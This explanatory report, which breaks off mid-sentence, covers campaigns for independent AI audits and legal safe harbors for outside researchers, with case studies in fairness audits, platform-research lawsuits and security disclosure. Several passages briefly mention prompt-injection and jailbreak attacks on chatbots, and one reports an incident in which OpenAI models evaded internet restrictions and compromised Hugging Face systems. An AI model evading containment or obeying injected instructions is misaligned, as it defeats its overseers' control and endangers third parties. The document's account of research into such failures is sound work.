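# Joint campaigns for independent AI audits and legal protection for outside researchers

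## Who wants outside testing of AI, and what stands in the way

Developers, the companies that train AI models and control access to them, test large models before release and publish some of the results. Outside testing is the same kind of work done by people who do not answer to the developer. Researchers who study discrimination, researchers who look for security holes, and organizations that worry about disasters have all pressed for more of it. They disagree about which risks of AI matter most, but they have repeatedly asked developers for the same two things: independent audits, and protection from lawsuits and account bans for people who test models in good faith without an invitation.

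### Three groups and one chatbot

Fairness researchers study the harm that automated systems already do to people and groups. They include academics who measure discrimination, specialists in algorithmic accountability, and civil-rights organizations. One of them might ask whether a chatbot tells a woman to seek less money than a man with the same qualifications. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026) tested this with 80,000 queries to four models, using only first names and pronouns to signal a candidate's gender. All four gave men higher salary targets, by an average of $1,594 for Llama 3.3 70B and $15,915 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) traces the method back to labour economists, who sent employers identical résumés under White-sounding and Black-sounding names and counted the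 call-backs. The same paper cites a test by Vohra and Ravikiran that varied names in hiring, lending and medical triage, in which none of the 36 planned comparisons survived statistical correction. Whether they asked for ratings or rankings mattered about as much as the applicants' demographics. Many teams should be allowed to run such tests, because one team's result settles little.

Security researchers look for exploitable weaknesses in computer systems and report them, often without anyone having hired them. They might test whether a stranger can hide an instruction in a web page that makes a chatbot hand over the user's private files when it reads the page. Under the established practice of coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw privately to those who can fix it and publishes only after an agreed delay, usually 90 days. Some companies pay for such reports through "bug bounties".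 Outsiders have already found many flaws in AI systems. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists a wide range of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, and attacks through languages that are scarce in training data.

Safety organizations such as METR, Redwood Research and Apollo Research focus mainly on severe risks from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Those risks include help with weapons and the loss of human control. One of these organizations might test whether the model behind a chatbot, given tools and a long task, would deceive its supervisors or break out of the computer it is confined to. Something close to this happened in 2026, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). During internal testing, OpenAI's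 models got around restrictions on internet access and compromised the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research (2026) argues that models working as autonomous agents are fundamentally harder to predict, verify or contain, and that tests for loss of control must therefore be hard to game.

### Being let in and being left alone

In an audit, someone appoints an assessor and the developer gives that assessor access, while a safe harbor means the developer takes no action against people who test its systems uninvited.

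The demand for AI audits borrows from accounting, where an outside firm examines a company's books. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want third parties with deep access to non-public information to verify developers' safety and security claims and judge their practices against relevant standards. Strictly, a third party is neither the developer nor its customer or contractor, though people often use the term for assessors whom the developer hires. "Audit" is also used loosely. Born and colleagues call their salary experiment an audit, although nobody appointed them and they saw only the models' answers. An audit does not certify that a system is safe. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) considers the science too young for independent evaluations to give confident assurance of safety, but values them as a snapshot of what a system can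 do and where it is vulnerable.

The other demand, for a legal safe harbor, comes from computer security. HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, describes a safe harbor as an organization's statement that it authorizes good-faith researchers and will not take legal action against them. Longpre and colleagues take their definition of good faith from a 2022 US Department of Justice policy written for security flaws. Under that definition, the tester's only purpose is to test, investigate or correct a flaw, the work avoids harm, and the findings serve mainly to improve security or safety. Longpre and colleagues extend it to any unwanted behavior of an AI system, so it covers racist answers as well as data leaks.

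The proposed protection has two parts. A legal safe harbor is a promise not to sue good-faith researchers. A technical safe harbor is a promise not to suspend their accounts, with independent review or an appeal if a company does so anyway. The technical safe harbor is included because researchers who lose their accounts cannot work, even if nobody sues them. Both promises have conditions, and a person who used a model to do harm could not claim either.

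Neither independent audits nor legal protection for outside researchers makes the other unnecessary. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists scale, diversity and independence as strengths of third-party evaluation, and notes that thousands of people are willing to do it. Audits inside a company involve far fewer people. In March 2026, one staff member spent three weeks on METR's first assessment inside Anthropic, but that person saw monitoring systems that no member of the public could have tested. Brundage and colleagues therefore ask for targeted safe harbors as well as audits. One of their co-authors, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, had also worked on the 2024 safe-harbor paper.

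### Four ways to reach a model

The simplest way for an outsider to test a model is through a consumer account, the ordinary login to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The tester sees what the public gets, which is a model combined with filters and hidden instructions. When the service refuses a request, the tester often cannot tell whether a filter blocked the question, the model generated the refusal, or the interface cut the answer short. The company may also change the product during the experiment. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) reviews the terms of six chatbots and finds that all six companies reserve the right to change the service without notice.

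A programming interface, or API, lets the tester's own software send the questions. This makes a study of 80,000 queries practical. An API also gives the tester some control over settings such as the randomness of the answers, and some developers have also returned the scores the model gives to its most likely next words. But the tester still needs an account, and the developer can close it or cap the number of requests.

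Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own machines, inspect it and retrain it, without needing an account that the developer could suspend. Longpre and colleagues gave this as a reason Meta's Llama models were popular among testers in 2024. But researchers would rather test the systems that millions of people use, and proprietary systems rarely allow this much access.

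Finally, a developer can grant private access by agreement. OpenAI describes three forms of it: independent evaluations in areas such as biosecurity and cybersecurity, reviews of the company's own testing methods, and probing by subject experts. The depth varies a great deal. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three levels:

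- **Black-box access**: the tester sends questions and sees outputs, sometimes with the model's written reasoning.
- **Grey-box access**: the tester also sees some internals, such as the probabilities behind each word.
- **White-box access**: the tester can examine the model's internal activity in full and retrain it.

Outside evaluators usually get only brief access to a model. For example, Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

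The embedded assessment goes further by having evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. METR conducted the first one over three weeks at Anthropic and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities in the systems that monitor the company's internal AI agents. Still, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) described safety testing as dependent on companies' voluntary cooperation. When Anthropic and OpenAI expanded their work with outside evaluators that autumn, Huo's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) found many questions about the field's independence.

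### Three obstacles

The first obstacle is the contract users accept when they open an account. The terms of service generally bind them to a usage policy, which lists forbidden uses. Testing whether a model will produce something forbidden usually means asking for it, and so breaking the contract. Pandit and colleagues examined the terms of Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Copilot, Le Chat and ChatGPT as they stood on November 6, 2025. All six companies could suspend or terminate a user's access for violations, and none explained what penalty each violation would bring. All but Google expressly banned jailbreaking and reverse engineering.

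A developer could also sue a researcher for breach of contract, but closing the researcher's account is quicker and doesn't require going to court. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating what he called its plagiarism problem. It is harder to say how much research such bans prevent, because the evidence comes largely from informal conversations among researchers and, as Longpre and colleagues acknowledge, leaves out people who gave up on the work.

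Anti-hacking law is the second obstacle. Under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, people who access a computer without authorization, or exceed the access they have, can be prosecuted or sued. A developer could argue that a tester who breaks its terms of service has violated the act, although courts have narrowed the act's reach. The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act also forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, and this rule might apply to someone who defeats a model's safeguards.

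The Justice Department's 2022 policy tells prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research, but it does not stop companies from suing. It also does not necessarily cover all AI research, as Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, points out in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*. Longpre and colleagues give an indirect example from AI. OpenAI, defending itself against a copyright suit by the *New York Times*, alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. Making that allegation against an opponent in court is different from suing an academic, but it might still worry a cautious university lawyer.

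The third obstacle is secrecy about internals, which a promise of leniency does not remove. Developers often do not disclose a model's size, design or training data, and they may use their most dangerous systems only in-house, where no customer can test them. Brundage and colleagues accept that much of this information should stay confidential, since it could help competitors or attackers. They propose showing it to auditors under controlled conditions. Even invited assessors face limits on access. When METR and Redwood Research went to OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face incident, they could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data.

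### Main events, 2016 to December 2026

- **June 2016:** Four academics and the publisher of *The Intercept* bring *Sandvig v. Lynch*, arguing that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act criminalizes tests for online discrimination.
- **2018:** Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru publish *Gender Shades*, a study of unequal error rates in commercial software that guesses gender from faces.
- **June 2021:** The US Supreme Court narrows the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren v. United States*.
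- **May 2022:** The Justice Department tells prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research.
- **July 2023:** AI companies promise the White House to encourage outsiders to report flaws, a promise whose fulfilment Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, later call uneven.
- **March 2024:** Researchers publish an open letter for a legal and technical safe harbor, which they explain on the blog of the Knight First Amendment Institute; more than 350 people sign.
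- **October 2024:** The Librarian of Congress declines to exempt research on generative AI from the copyright law's ban on bypassing technical locks.
- **March 13, 2025:** Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, present a 34-author plan for reporting AI flaws.
- **July 2025:** The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears, with a role for independent external evaluators.
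- **September 29, 2025:** California enacts a transparency law for frontier developers, as the California Governor's Office announces in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (2025).
- **January 20, 2026:** HackerOne (2026) launches a standard safe harbor for AI research that companies can adopt.
- **March 2026:** METR carries out the first embedded assessment, at Anthropic.
- **July and August 2026:** METR and Redwood Research investigate the Hugging Face incident, with six days on site at OpenAI.
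- **By September 2026:** Illinois adopts SB 315, under which large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year.
- **September 9, 2026:** California's governor signs SB 813, on independent verification of AI, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors, CIO Dive reports.
- **September 22, 2026:** OpenAI publishes four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*.
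- **By the end of September 2026:** The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI commit to hosting embedded assessments.
- **December 2026:** California prepares for SB 813, a voluntary scheme that takes effect on January 1, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

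## The fairness researchers' case: discrimination is found by people who did not ask permission

Fairness researchers argue that companies have little incentive to look for discrimination in their own products. A company has to pay for the search, and if it finds discrimination, it faces bad publicity, a costly repair and perhaps a lawsuit from the people it treated worse. If it doesn't look, it will often avoid all of this, because those people rarely know. A woman who sees few ads for well-paid jobs cannot see the ads that men get, so somebody has to compare many people's results. The researchers say that whoever does this must not need the company's consent, because a company that could refuse would probably refuse its harshest critics first.

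Much of their evidence comes from social media. Facebook's CrowdTangle tool let journalists see which posts drew the most reactions. Abdo, Krishnan and colleagues (2022) recount in *A Safe Harbor for Platform Research*, a white paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that Facebook broke up the team behind the tool after journalists used it for a series of critical stories. Brian Boland, who had overseen CrowdTangle, told the *New York Times* that Facebook did not want to invest in understanding the impact of its core products. Facebook did share a library of political ads, which it called comprehensive, but tens of thousands of ads were missing from it.

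Companies sometimes check their own systems for bias. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) reports that Twitter's staff and outside researchers both confirmed that the company's photo-cropping software favored white faces, and that Twitter stopped using it for most previews. The paper also notes that most AI audits are internal, so the public does not always hear of them. Outsiders therefore often can't tell whether a company has checked for bias or what it found.

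### Two audits that nobody commissioned

COMPAS is a risk score that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In 2016 the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica tested it for racial bias, which few people had done for any such tool. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* cites a 2013 review in which two researchers examined 19 of these tools and found that most had only one or two American validation studies, often by the people who had built the tool.

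ProPublica did not need the consent of Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS. Florida has strong open-records laws, and the reporters used them to get two years of scores, covering 18,610 people, from the sheriff of Broward County. They kept the 11,757 people scored before trial, matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth, and looked for a new arrest within two years. For 7,214 of these people they had a full two years of follow-up. They treated every score above "low" as a prediction that the person would reoffend, and compared the predictions with what happened:

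| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, but COMPAS rated them higher risk | 45% | 23% |
| Reoffended, but COMPAS rated them low risk | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those COMPAS rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its case for bias on the first two rows. Northpointe rejected that case using a different definition of fairness, which relied on the third row, where a higher-risk score meant roughly the same thing whatever the defendant's race.

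Both sides had done their sums correctly, and the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova soon showed why they could not agree. Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends, *V* the share of those rated higher risk who go on to reoffend, and *M* the share of reoffenders whom the score misses. The share of non-reoffenders wrongly rated higher risk is then

*p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *V*)/*V* × (1 − *M*).

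In ProPublica's sample, *p* was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If COMPAS had given both groups the same *V* and *M*, 63% and 28%, the false alarm rate would still have been 45% for Black defendants and 27% for white defendants. No score can make all three rows equal unless the groups reoffend at the same rate or the score is perfect. Somebody has to choose which inequality to accept, and few people outside the field knew this before the audit.

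*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that ProPublica had also made a data-processing error, which inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error distorts the third row of the table but barely affects the first two, on which the charge of bias rests. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder in the federal courts' probation journal, went further, calling the statistics faulty and concluding that ProPublica had failed to show racial bias in COMPAS. An uninvited audit can be wrong, like any other, but critics could check this one because ProPublica had published its data and method.

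The other famous audit tested software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) suspected that the standard test photographs hid a problem, since about 80% of the faces in one collection and 86% in another were lighter-skinned. They built a new collection, balanced by gender and skin type, from portraits of members of parliament in three African and three European countries, and used it to test commercial services from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++. *Gender Shades* reports error rates of up to 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women. A service could therefore score well on the older collections while misclassifying about a third of darker-skinned women.

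Naming the companies seems to have led them to reduce their error rates. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out. Among darker-skinned women, IBM's error rate had fallen from 34.7% to 17.0%, Microsoft's from 20.8% to 1.5% and Face++'s from 34.5% to 4.1%. Amazon's was 31.4% and Kairos's was 22.5%, close to where the named companies had started. The sample was only five companies, not randomly assigned, so the named three might have improved anyway. But if the whole industry had been getting better, Amazon and Kairos should have improved too.

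The improvement may also have been narrow. *Saving Face* (2020) tested facial-analysis services on several tasks and found that Amazon and Microsoft had their smallest gaps between groups in gender classification, the task on which outsiders had publicly embarrassed them. Companies may fix only the problems that an audit measures.

### Testing with invented people

ProPublica could get the scores it studied from a sheriff, and Buolamwini and Gebru could send photographs to a service open to any customer. Most websites are harder to test because they show each visitor something different and keep no public record of what they showed. To find out how a jobs site treats women, a tester has to visit it both as a woman and as a man.

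The technique, called paired testing, is older than the web. Civil-rights groups used to send a Black tester and a white tester, with matching incomes and stories, to ask about the same apartment. Online, the tester builds two full profiles that differ only in the name, like the résumés in the labour economists' experiments, then runs the same searches from both at the same hour and records the results. One pair proves nothing, since websites vary their results all the time. The tester therefore runs many pairs, plus some pairs of identical profiles to measure how much the results differ by chance. If the gap between the Black and white profiles is clearly larger than that, race is the likely cause.

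TheirTube used six invented YouTube users with different politics to show how the site's recommendations diverged. Others have tested platforms by buying ads. In 2016 ProPublica bought a Facebook ad aimed at house-hunters that excluded anyone with an "affinity" for African-American, Asian-American or Hispanic people. Three years later, researchers at Northeastern University, the University of Southern California and the nonprofit Upturn bought ads without any such targeting, and Facebook's software still delivered them unevenly by race and gender. This uneven delivery is harder to discover just by asking, because neither the advertisers nor the people who missed the ads had any way to notice it.

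A paired test breaks a website's terms of service almost by definition. According to Abdo and colleagues, Facebook's terms required people to use their everyday name, give accurate information about themselves and keep only one account. The terms also banned collecting data automatically without prior permission and helping anyone else break these rules. Facebook claimed that some of the bans still applied to people after it had closed their accounts.

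Platforms have decent reasons for such rules. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, exploited Facebook users' personal data, and Clearview AI built a face-recognition business on photographs copied from the web. A fraudster's fake profile also looks much like a researcher's. Abdo and colleagues accept this but argue that the law already distinguishes good uses from bad ones in other areas, for example by letting medical researchers use sensitive health records under conditions.

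Chatbots make part of this testing easier because the tester can usually describe the invented person in the question, as Born and colleagues did in their salary experiment, and doesn't need a false account. Testers would need false accounts again if the assistant remembered its users.

### Is it a crime to lie to a website?

In June 2016 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued the federal government on behalf of four academics and a news publisher, in the case that became *Sandvig v. Barr*. Two of the academics, Alan Mislove and Christo Wilson of Northeastern, wanted to post profiles of invented job-seekers on hiring sites to test whether the sites ranked them differently by race or gender. The sites' terms forbade false profiles, and the Justice Department had sometimes treated a breach of terms as unauthorized access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The researchers had not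 been charged, but they argued that the threat of prosecution already violated their freedom of speech. Their concern had some basis, because testimony from the department indicated that it could prosecute a breach that did only trivial harm.

Judge John Bates ruled in March 2020 that the plan would not break the act. Anyone could open an account on these sites, and he did not accept that a website's owner could make conduct criminal by forbidding it in the terms of service. Because the plan would not be a crime, he dismissed the case as moot without deciding whether the Constitution protects such research. Other courts could read the act differently, and a website could still sue for breach of contract.

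The Supreme Court took up the same law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had looked up a license plate in a police database in return for money. He was allowed to use the database, but not for that purpose. The court overturned his conviction, reasoning that the law makes it an offense to access information that is off limits, but that a bad purpose does not make permitted access a crime.

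This helps researchers, since a jobs site opens the gate to anyone who signs up, but the justices said in a footnote that they were not deciding whether only technical barriers count as gates or whether a contract can be one too. Abdo and colleagues list cases this leaves open. A platform might reword "you may not collect data automatically" as "you may not enter if you collect data automatically". It might write to a researcher to revoke permission. It might put up a puzzle meant to stop software, which the researcher's program then solves. It was also unclear whether opening an account under a false name counted as getting past a gate, which is the question a paired tester most needs answered.

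In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, hiQ Labs used software to collect, or scrape, public LinkedIn profiles and sold employers predictions about which staff might leave. When LinkedIn ordered it to stop in 2017, hiQ sued for the right to continue. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, sided with hiQ at a preliminary stage in 2019 and again, after *Van Buren*, in April 2022. The judges reasoned that pages anyone can read without logging in probably have no barrier to access. They also thought the public interest favored hiQ, which had argued that companies with large stores of data should not decide who else may collect it.

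hiQ then lost on the contract. In November 2022 a district judge held that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, both by scraping and through contractors who had set up false profiles. The case ended the next month with a judgment of $500,000 against hiQ. As a business selling data, hiQ was a poor stand-in for a university, and the court did not have to consider whether public-interest research deserves different treatment. Still, false profiles are the raw material of a paired test, and here a court had found that using them broke a binding contract.

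### Losing access without a lawsuit

Two disputes in 2021 never reached a judge. Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy of New York University studied disinformation in Facebook ads. Thousands of volunteers installed their browser extension, Ad Observer, which copied the ads Facebook showed them and some information about how the advertiser had targeted each one. The researchers needed the targeting information to see who was being misled, and Facebook's own library of political ads left it out.

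In the fall of 2020 Facebook sent the researchers a letter demanding that they stop their automated data collection, which its terms banned. They refused. In August 2021 Facebook suspended their personal accounts, which also cut them off from the ad library and CrowdTangle. Facebook said it was protecting the privacy of people whose data the extension gathered without their consent, and cited its privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The researchers replied that those people were advertisers, whose ads were public anyway.

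Within days, Samuel Levine, then acting head of the FTC's consumer-protection bureau, rejected Facebook's account of the settlement. He wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that it did not prevent Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. That removed the company's best excuse, but Levine did not order Facebook to restore the accounts. Abdo and colleagues, whose institute represented Edelson and McCoy, think researchers would have good arguments against such terms in court. Few researchers have the money or the nerve to test those arguments.

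AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit in Berlin, studied Instagram using an extension that about 1,500 volunteers had installed to record what the app showed them. Early results suggested that Instagram favored pictures of people showing more skin. Facebook, which owned Instagram, disputed the findings. In May 2021 it told AlgorithmWatch that the project broke its terms and European privacy law, and spoke of moving to "more formal engagement" if they could not resolve the matter. AlgorithmWatch took this as a threat to sue, ended the project in July and deleted the data. Facebook denied that it had threatened a lawsuit. No court examined whether the project had broken Facebook's terms or privacy law. European Union law has since given vetted researchers a right to some platform data.

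### X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate

In July 2023, Elon Musk's X, formerly Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that reports on hate speech and disinformation. That February, CCDH had published *Toxic Twitter*, which estimated that ten accounts Musk had reinstated would bring in up to $19 million a year in advertising. Its staff had used a scraping tool to collect 9,615 public tweets from the accounts, and the site's terms banned scraping. X claimed breach of contract and, over separate data that CCDH had accessed with another organization's login, a violation of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. It sought tens of millions of dollars for the advertisers it had lost.

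Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case in March 2024. "This case is about punishing the Defendants for their speech," he wrote in the *Order Granting CCDH Motion to Dismiss and Strike* (2024).

The contract claim failed because the losses X claimed were not foreseeable. Under California law, a party that breaks a contract pays only for losses it could have foreseen when it signed. CCDH had accepted Twitter's terms in 2019, when Musk did not own the company and nobody could have predicted that the site would readmit accounts it had banned for hate speech. X's lawyers answered that users know the site's policies may change. Breyer replied that this reasoning would make any change foreseeable and the requirement meaningless.

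Breyer also found a constitutional problem with X's claim for lost advertising revenue. Advertisers had left because of what CCDH wrote, and X conceded that it would have lost none of this revenue if CCDH had scraped the site and published nothing. A company that wants compensation for damaging speech must normally prove defamation, which is hard to do, and Breyer held that X could not avoid this by suing for breach of contract. At the hearing, X offered to add other losses, such as the hours its engineers had spent investigating. Breyer thought this would also be futile, because CCDH had collected a few thousand public posts with the site's own search function.

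Breyer's ruling does not say that researchers may ignore a ban on scraping. It distinguishes CCDH's modest collection from scraping that floods a company's servers, and a platform that could prove real technical costs might do better. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, explains that the computer-fraud claim failed for a similar reason, because X did not adequately allege a loss. In May 2024 X lost another scraping suit in the same court, against a data-selling company and partly on copyright grounds, according to Techdirt's *Musk’s ExTwitter Fumbles Copyright Law, Loses Data Scraping Lawsuit* (2024).

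X appealed. MediaPost's *X Petitions To Revive Claims Against Hate Speech Researchers* reports that X says it sued over unlawful access to its data, not over the report, and that CCDH was doing activism rather than newsgathering. In a brief supporting CCDH (EFF, 2024), the Knight Institute, the ACLU and EFF asked the Ninth Circuit to go further than Breyer had, arguing that contract terms that chill speech on matters of public interest are void in California.

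The Ninth Circuit heard the case on September 30, 2026. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* described the judges as skeptical of X. One questioned the claim for damages, and another doubted that the nonprofits could be liable for publishing true information. In early December 2026, the Knight Institute's page *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate* still listed the appeal as awaiting decision. If X loses on damages alone, researchers still won't know whether an anti-scraping clause binds them.

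### A safe harbor for platform research

The Knight Institute had first approached Facebook directly, asking it in 2018 to amend its terms so that public-interest researchers could collect data automatically and open research accounts, provided they protected users' privacy. Facebook considered this for months before refusing, saying it could not tell good-faith uses of these tools from bad-faith ones.

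So the institute turned to Congress. The bill that Abdo and colleagues drafted would block both civil claims and criminal charges against a person who gathers information from a platform, if the project meets certain conditions:

- **Method:** the person collects data by software, receives it from consenting users, or uses research accounts.
- **Material:** the data are publicly available posts, information about ads, or other categories that the FTC approves.
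- **Purpose:** the project aims to inform the public about a matter of public concern, and nobody uses the data for anything else or passes them to a government body.
- **Care:** the person takes reasonable steps to protect users' privacy and to avoid misleading them, and does not materially burden the platform's systems.

The bill would protect projects regardless of who runs them, so a blogger could claim protection as easily as a professor. The drafters did not want platforms or officials deciding who counts as a journalist. Nobody would need approval in advance. This openness creates uncertainty, because if a platform sued, the researcher would have to show a court that the project had met every condition.

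The draft bill would stop lawsuits and prosecutions, but platforms could still put up technical barriers and close accounts. Facebook cut off Edelson and McCoy from its research tools without suing them, so this bill alone would not have preserved their access.

Senators Chris Coons, Rob Portman and Amy Klobuchar put the text almost word for word into their draft Platform Accountability and Transparency Act. Section 9 of S. 5339, a bill in the US Congress that ended in January 2023, contains a safe harbor for social media research. The bill did not become law. On its *Platform Accountability and Transparency* page, the Knight Institute still says it has "long called for" a legislative safe harbor.

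The 2024 proposal for AI grew out of this one. Longpre and colleagues cite the platform safe harbor as prior work and warn that AI companies could repeat the history of social media. They ask companies for voluntary promises, which need no act of Congress. They also ask companies to protect researchers' accounts, which the platform bill did not do. AI researchers need this protection more than platform researchers do, because anyone can read a public post, but usually only the logged-in user can see a leading chatbot's answers.

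## The security researchers' case: extend the rules for reporting software flaws to AI

Companies were threatening security researchers with the anti-hacking law long before fairness researchers went to court over it, and security researchers have since won more protection. By 2022, many large organizations invited outsiders to attack their systems, and the Justice Department had told prosecutors not to charge people who test security in good faith. Security researchers argue that this arrangement works and should also cover AI models, including flaws unrelated to security.

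### From lawsuits to bounties

Coordinated disclosure gives a company time to reproduce a flaw, judge how serious it is and send out a repair before the researcher publishes, usually with credit from the company. If the researcher publishes immediately, criminals can use the flaw before anyone has a fix. If the researcher tells only the company, it may ignore the report for years because it faces no public pressure to act. When many companies use the faulty component, a neutral body such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can warn them all before the flaw becomes public.

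A company that runs a bug bounty pays outsiders for reporting flaws. It publishes a "scope", which lists the systems they may attack, along with the methods it forbids and what it pays for each grade of flaw. Many organizations publish similar rules but pay nothing.

Companies used to respond with legal action instead. In August 2008 three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology were about to present flaws in the Boston subway's fare cards at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. The transit authority sued them under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and won a temporary order that stopped the talk. The order did little to keep the flaws secret, because the conference had already handed out the slides and the authority had attached the students' confidential report to its own public court papers. Another judge let the order lapse ten days later. By the end of the year the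 authority had dropped the suit and the students had agreed to help it improve the system.

Other organizations realized that legal threats scare off people who would have reported a flaw but do not deter thieves. Outside testers were also cheap. In 2016 the US Defense Department ran a trial bounty called "Hack the Pentagon" and received 138 valid reports for about $150,000. Ash Carter, then secretary of defense, estimated that hiring a firm instead would have cost more than $1 million.

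HackerOne, which ran that trial, adds a legal reason. Many privacy laws treat authorized and unauthorized access differently, so a company that has authorized good-faith testing may be able to argue that a tester's access was not a data breach it has to report. HackerOne has a commercial interest in such programs. But the organizations that now promise not to sue testers include General Motors, John Deere and the British Ministry of Defence, which are not known for tolerating intruders.

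### What the Justice Department promised in 2022

In May 2022 the Justice Department changed its policy on charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Federal prosecutors should now decline a case if the evidence shows that the defendant was doing good-faith security research. Somebody who looks for flaws in order to extort money from the owner does not qualify, even if they call it research. Longpre and colleagues later adapted the policy's definition of good faith for AI.

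The department also gave examples of terms-of-service violations that were too trivial to charge on their own. One was creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites, which is close to what Alan Mislove and Christo Wilson had gone to court for permission to do.

The policy is only an instruction to federal prosecutors. A later attorney general can withdraw it, defendants cannot enforce it in court, and states have computer-crime laws of their own. The policy also doesn't bind companies, which can sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act if they can show, for example, at least $5,000 in losses. They can also sue for breach of contract, as LinkedIn did successfully against hiQ.

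For AI research there is a further difficulty, because the definition covers only testing for "a security flaw or vulnerability".

### A biased answer is not a break-in

In computer security, a vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone do something the system's owner did not allow. For example, a chatbot might give a user's private files to a stranger. A chatbot that advises women to ask for lower salaries than men also has a defect, but one that involves no break-in or leak.

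In an analysis for the Hacking Policy Council, an industry coalition, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy lists inaccuracy, toxic language, copyright infringement and fake intimate images as other defects of this kind. It argues that existing legal protections may not cover searching for them. Companies' disclosure policies usually exclude them too, so a person who finds such a flaw may have no protection and nobody to send the report to. Longpre and Appel's 2025 plan for reporting AI flaws tries to solve the problem of where to send reports.

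The 2022 definition covers only testers who were looking for a security flaw. Their findings must also promote "security or safety". A lawyer could argue that safety includes not suffering discrimination, but a cautious university would not want to rely on such a broad reading.

The gap matters more for some tests than for others. Born and colleagues asked four models ordinary questions, which seems unlikely to support a hacking case. Testers who have to defeat a safeguard face more legal risk. The Hacking Policy Council's examples included manipulating a system into discriminating by race or producing synthetic child abuse material. A tester who produced such an image might also commit a separate crime, and a developer's promise not to sue would be no defense to it.

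### Asking the Copyright Office for an exemption

In 2023 and 2024, supporters tried to close part of the gap in legal protection by seeking an exemption from Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the 1998 ban on bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. Congress had films and music in mind, but software is also copyrighted, so the ban can apply to people who repair tractors or test medical devices.

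Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt particular uses from the ban on breaking digital locks for the next three years, acting on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the US Copyright Office. Applicants must show that their use does not infringe copyright and that the ban hinders it or soon will. Good-faith security research already had such an exemption, with a definition much like the Justice Department's.

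The new request began as a fairness request, when a petitioner named Weiss asked for permission to get past the locks on generative AI models to study their biases. HackerOne, the Hacking Policy Council and OpenPolicy then filed in support, and academics led by Kevin Klyman joined them in the reply round. Klyman and Shayne Longpre, who spoke at the hearing, both helped write the 2024 safe-harbor paper.

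The request became broader as more people joined. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the Hacking Policy Council first asked for an exemption for research into AI "alignment", a term used mostly by people who worry about whether advanced AI will do what its makers intend. The academics preferred "trustworthiness", which they considered broader and more common, and the council adopted it. With that term, the exemption could cover research into biased answers, dangerous answers and leaks. Supporters also wanted it to cover more than generative AI. At the April 2024 hearing, Longpre called the distinction between generative and other AI "a little bit artificial".

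The supporters had some help from inside the government. John Lynch, who headed the Justice Department's computer-crime section, and Senator Mark Warner, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, each wrote to the Copyright Office to stress the value of research into the safety and trustworthiness of AI.

No AI developer filed an objection under its own name. The opponents were ACT, an association of app makers, the two bodies that license the copy protection on DVDs and Blu-ray discs, and a group of copyright owners filing as Joint Creators II. They made three main objections:

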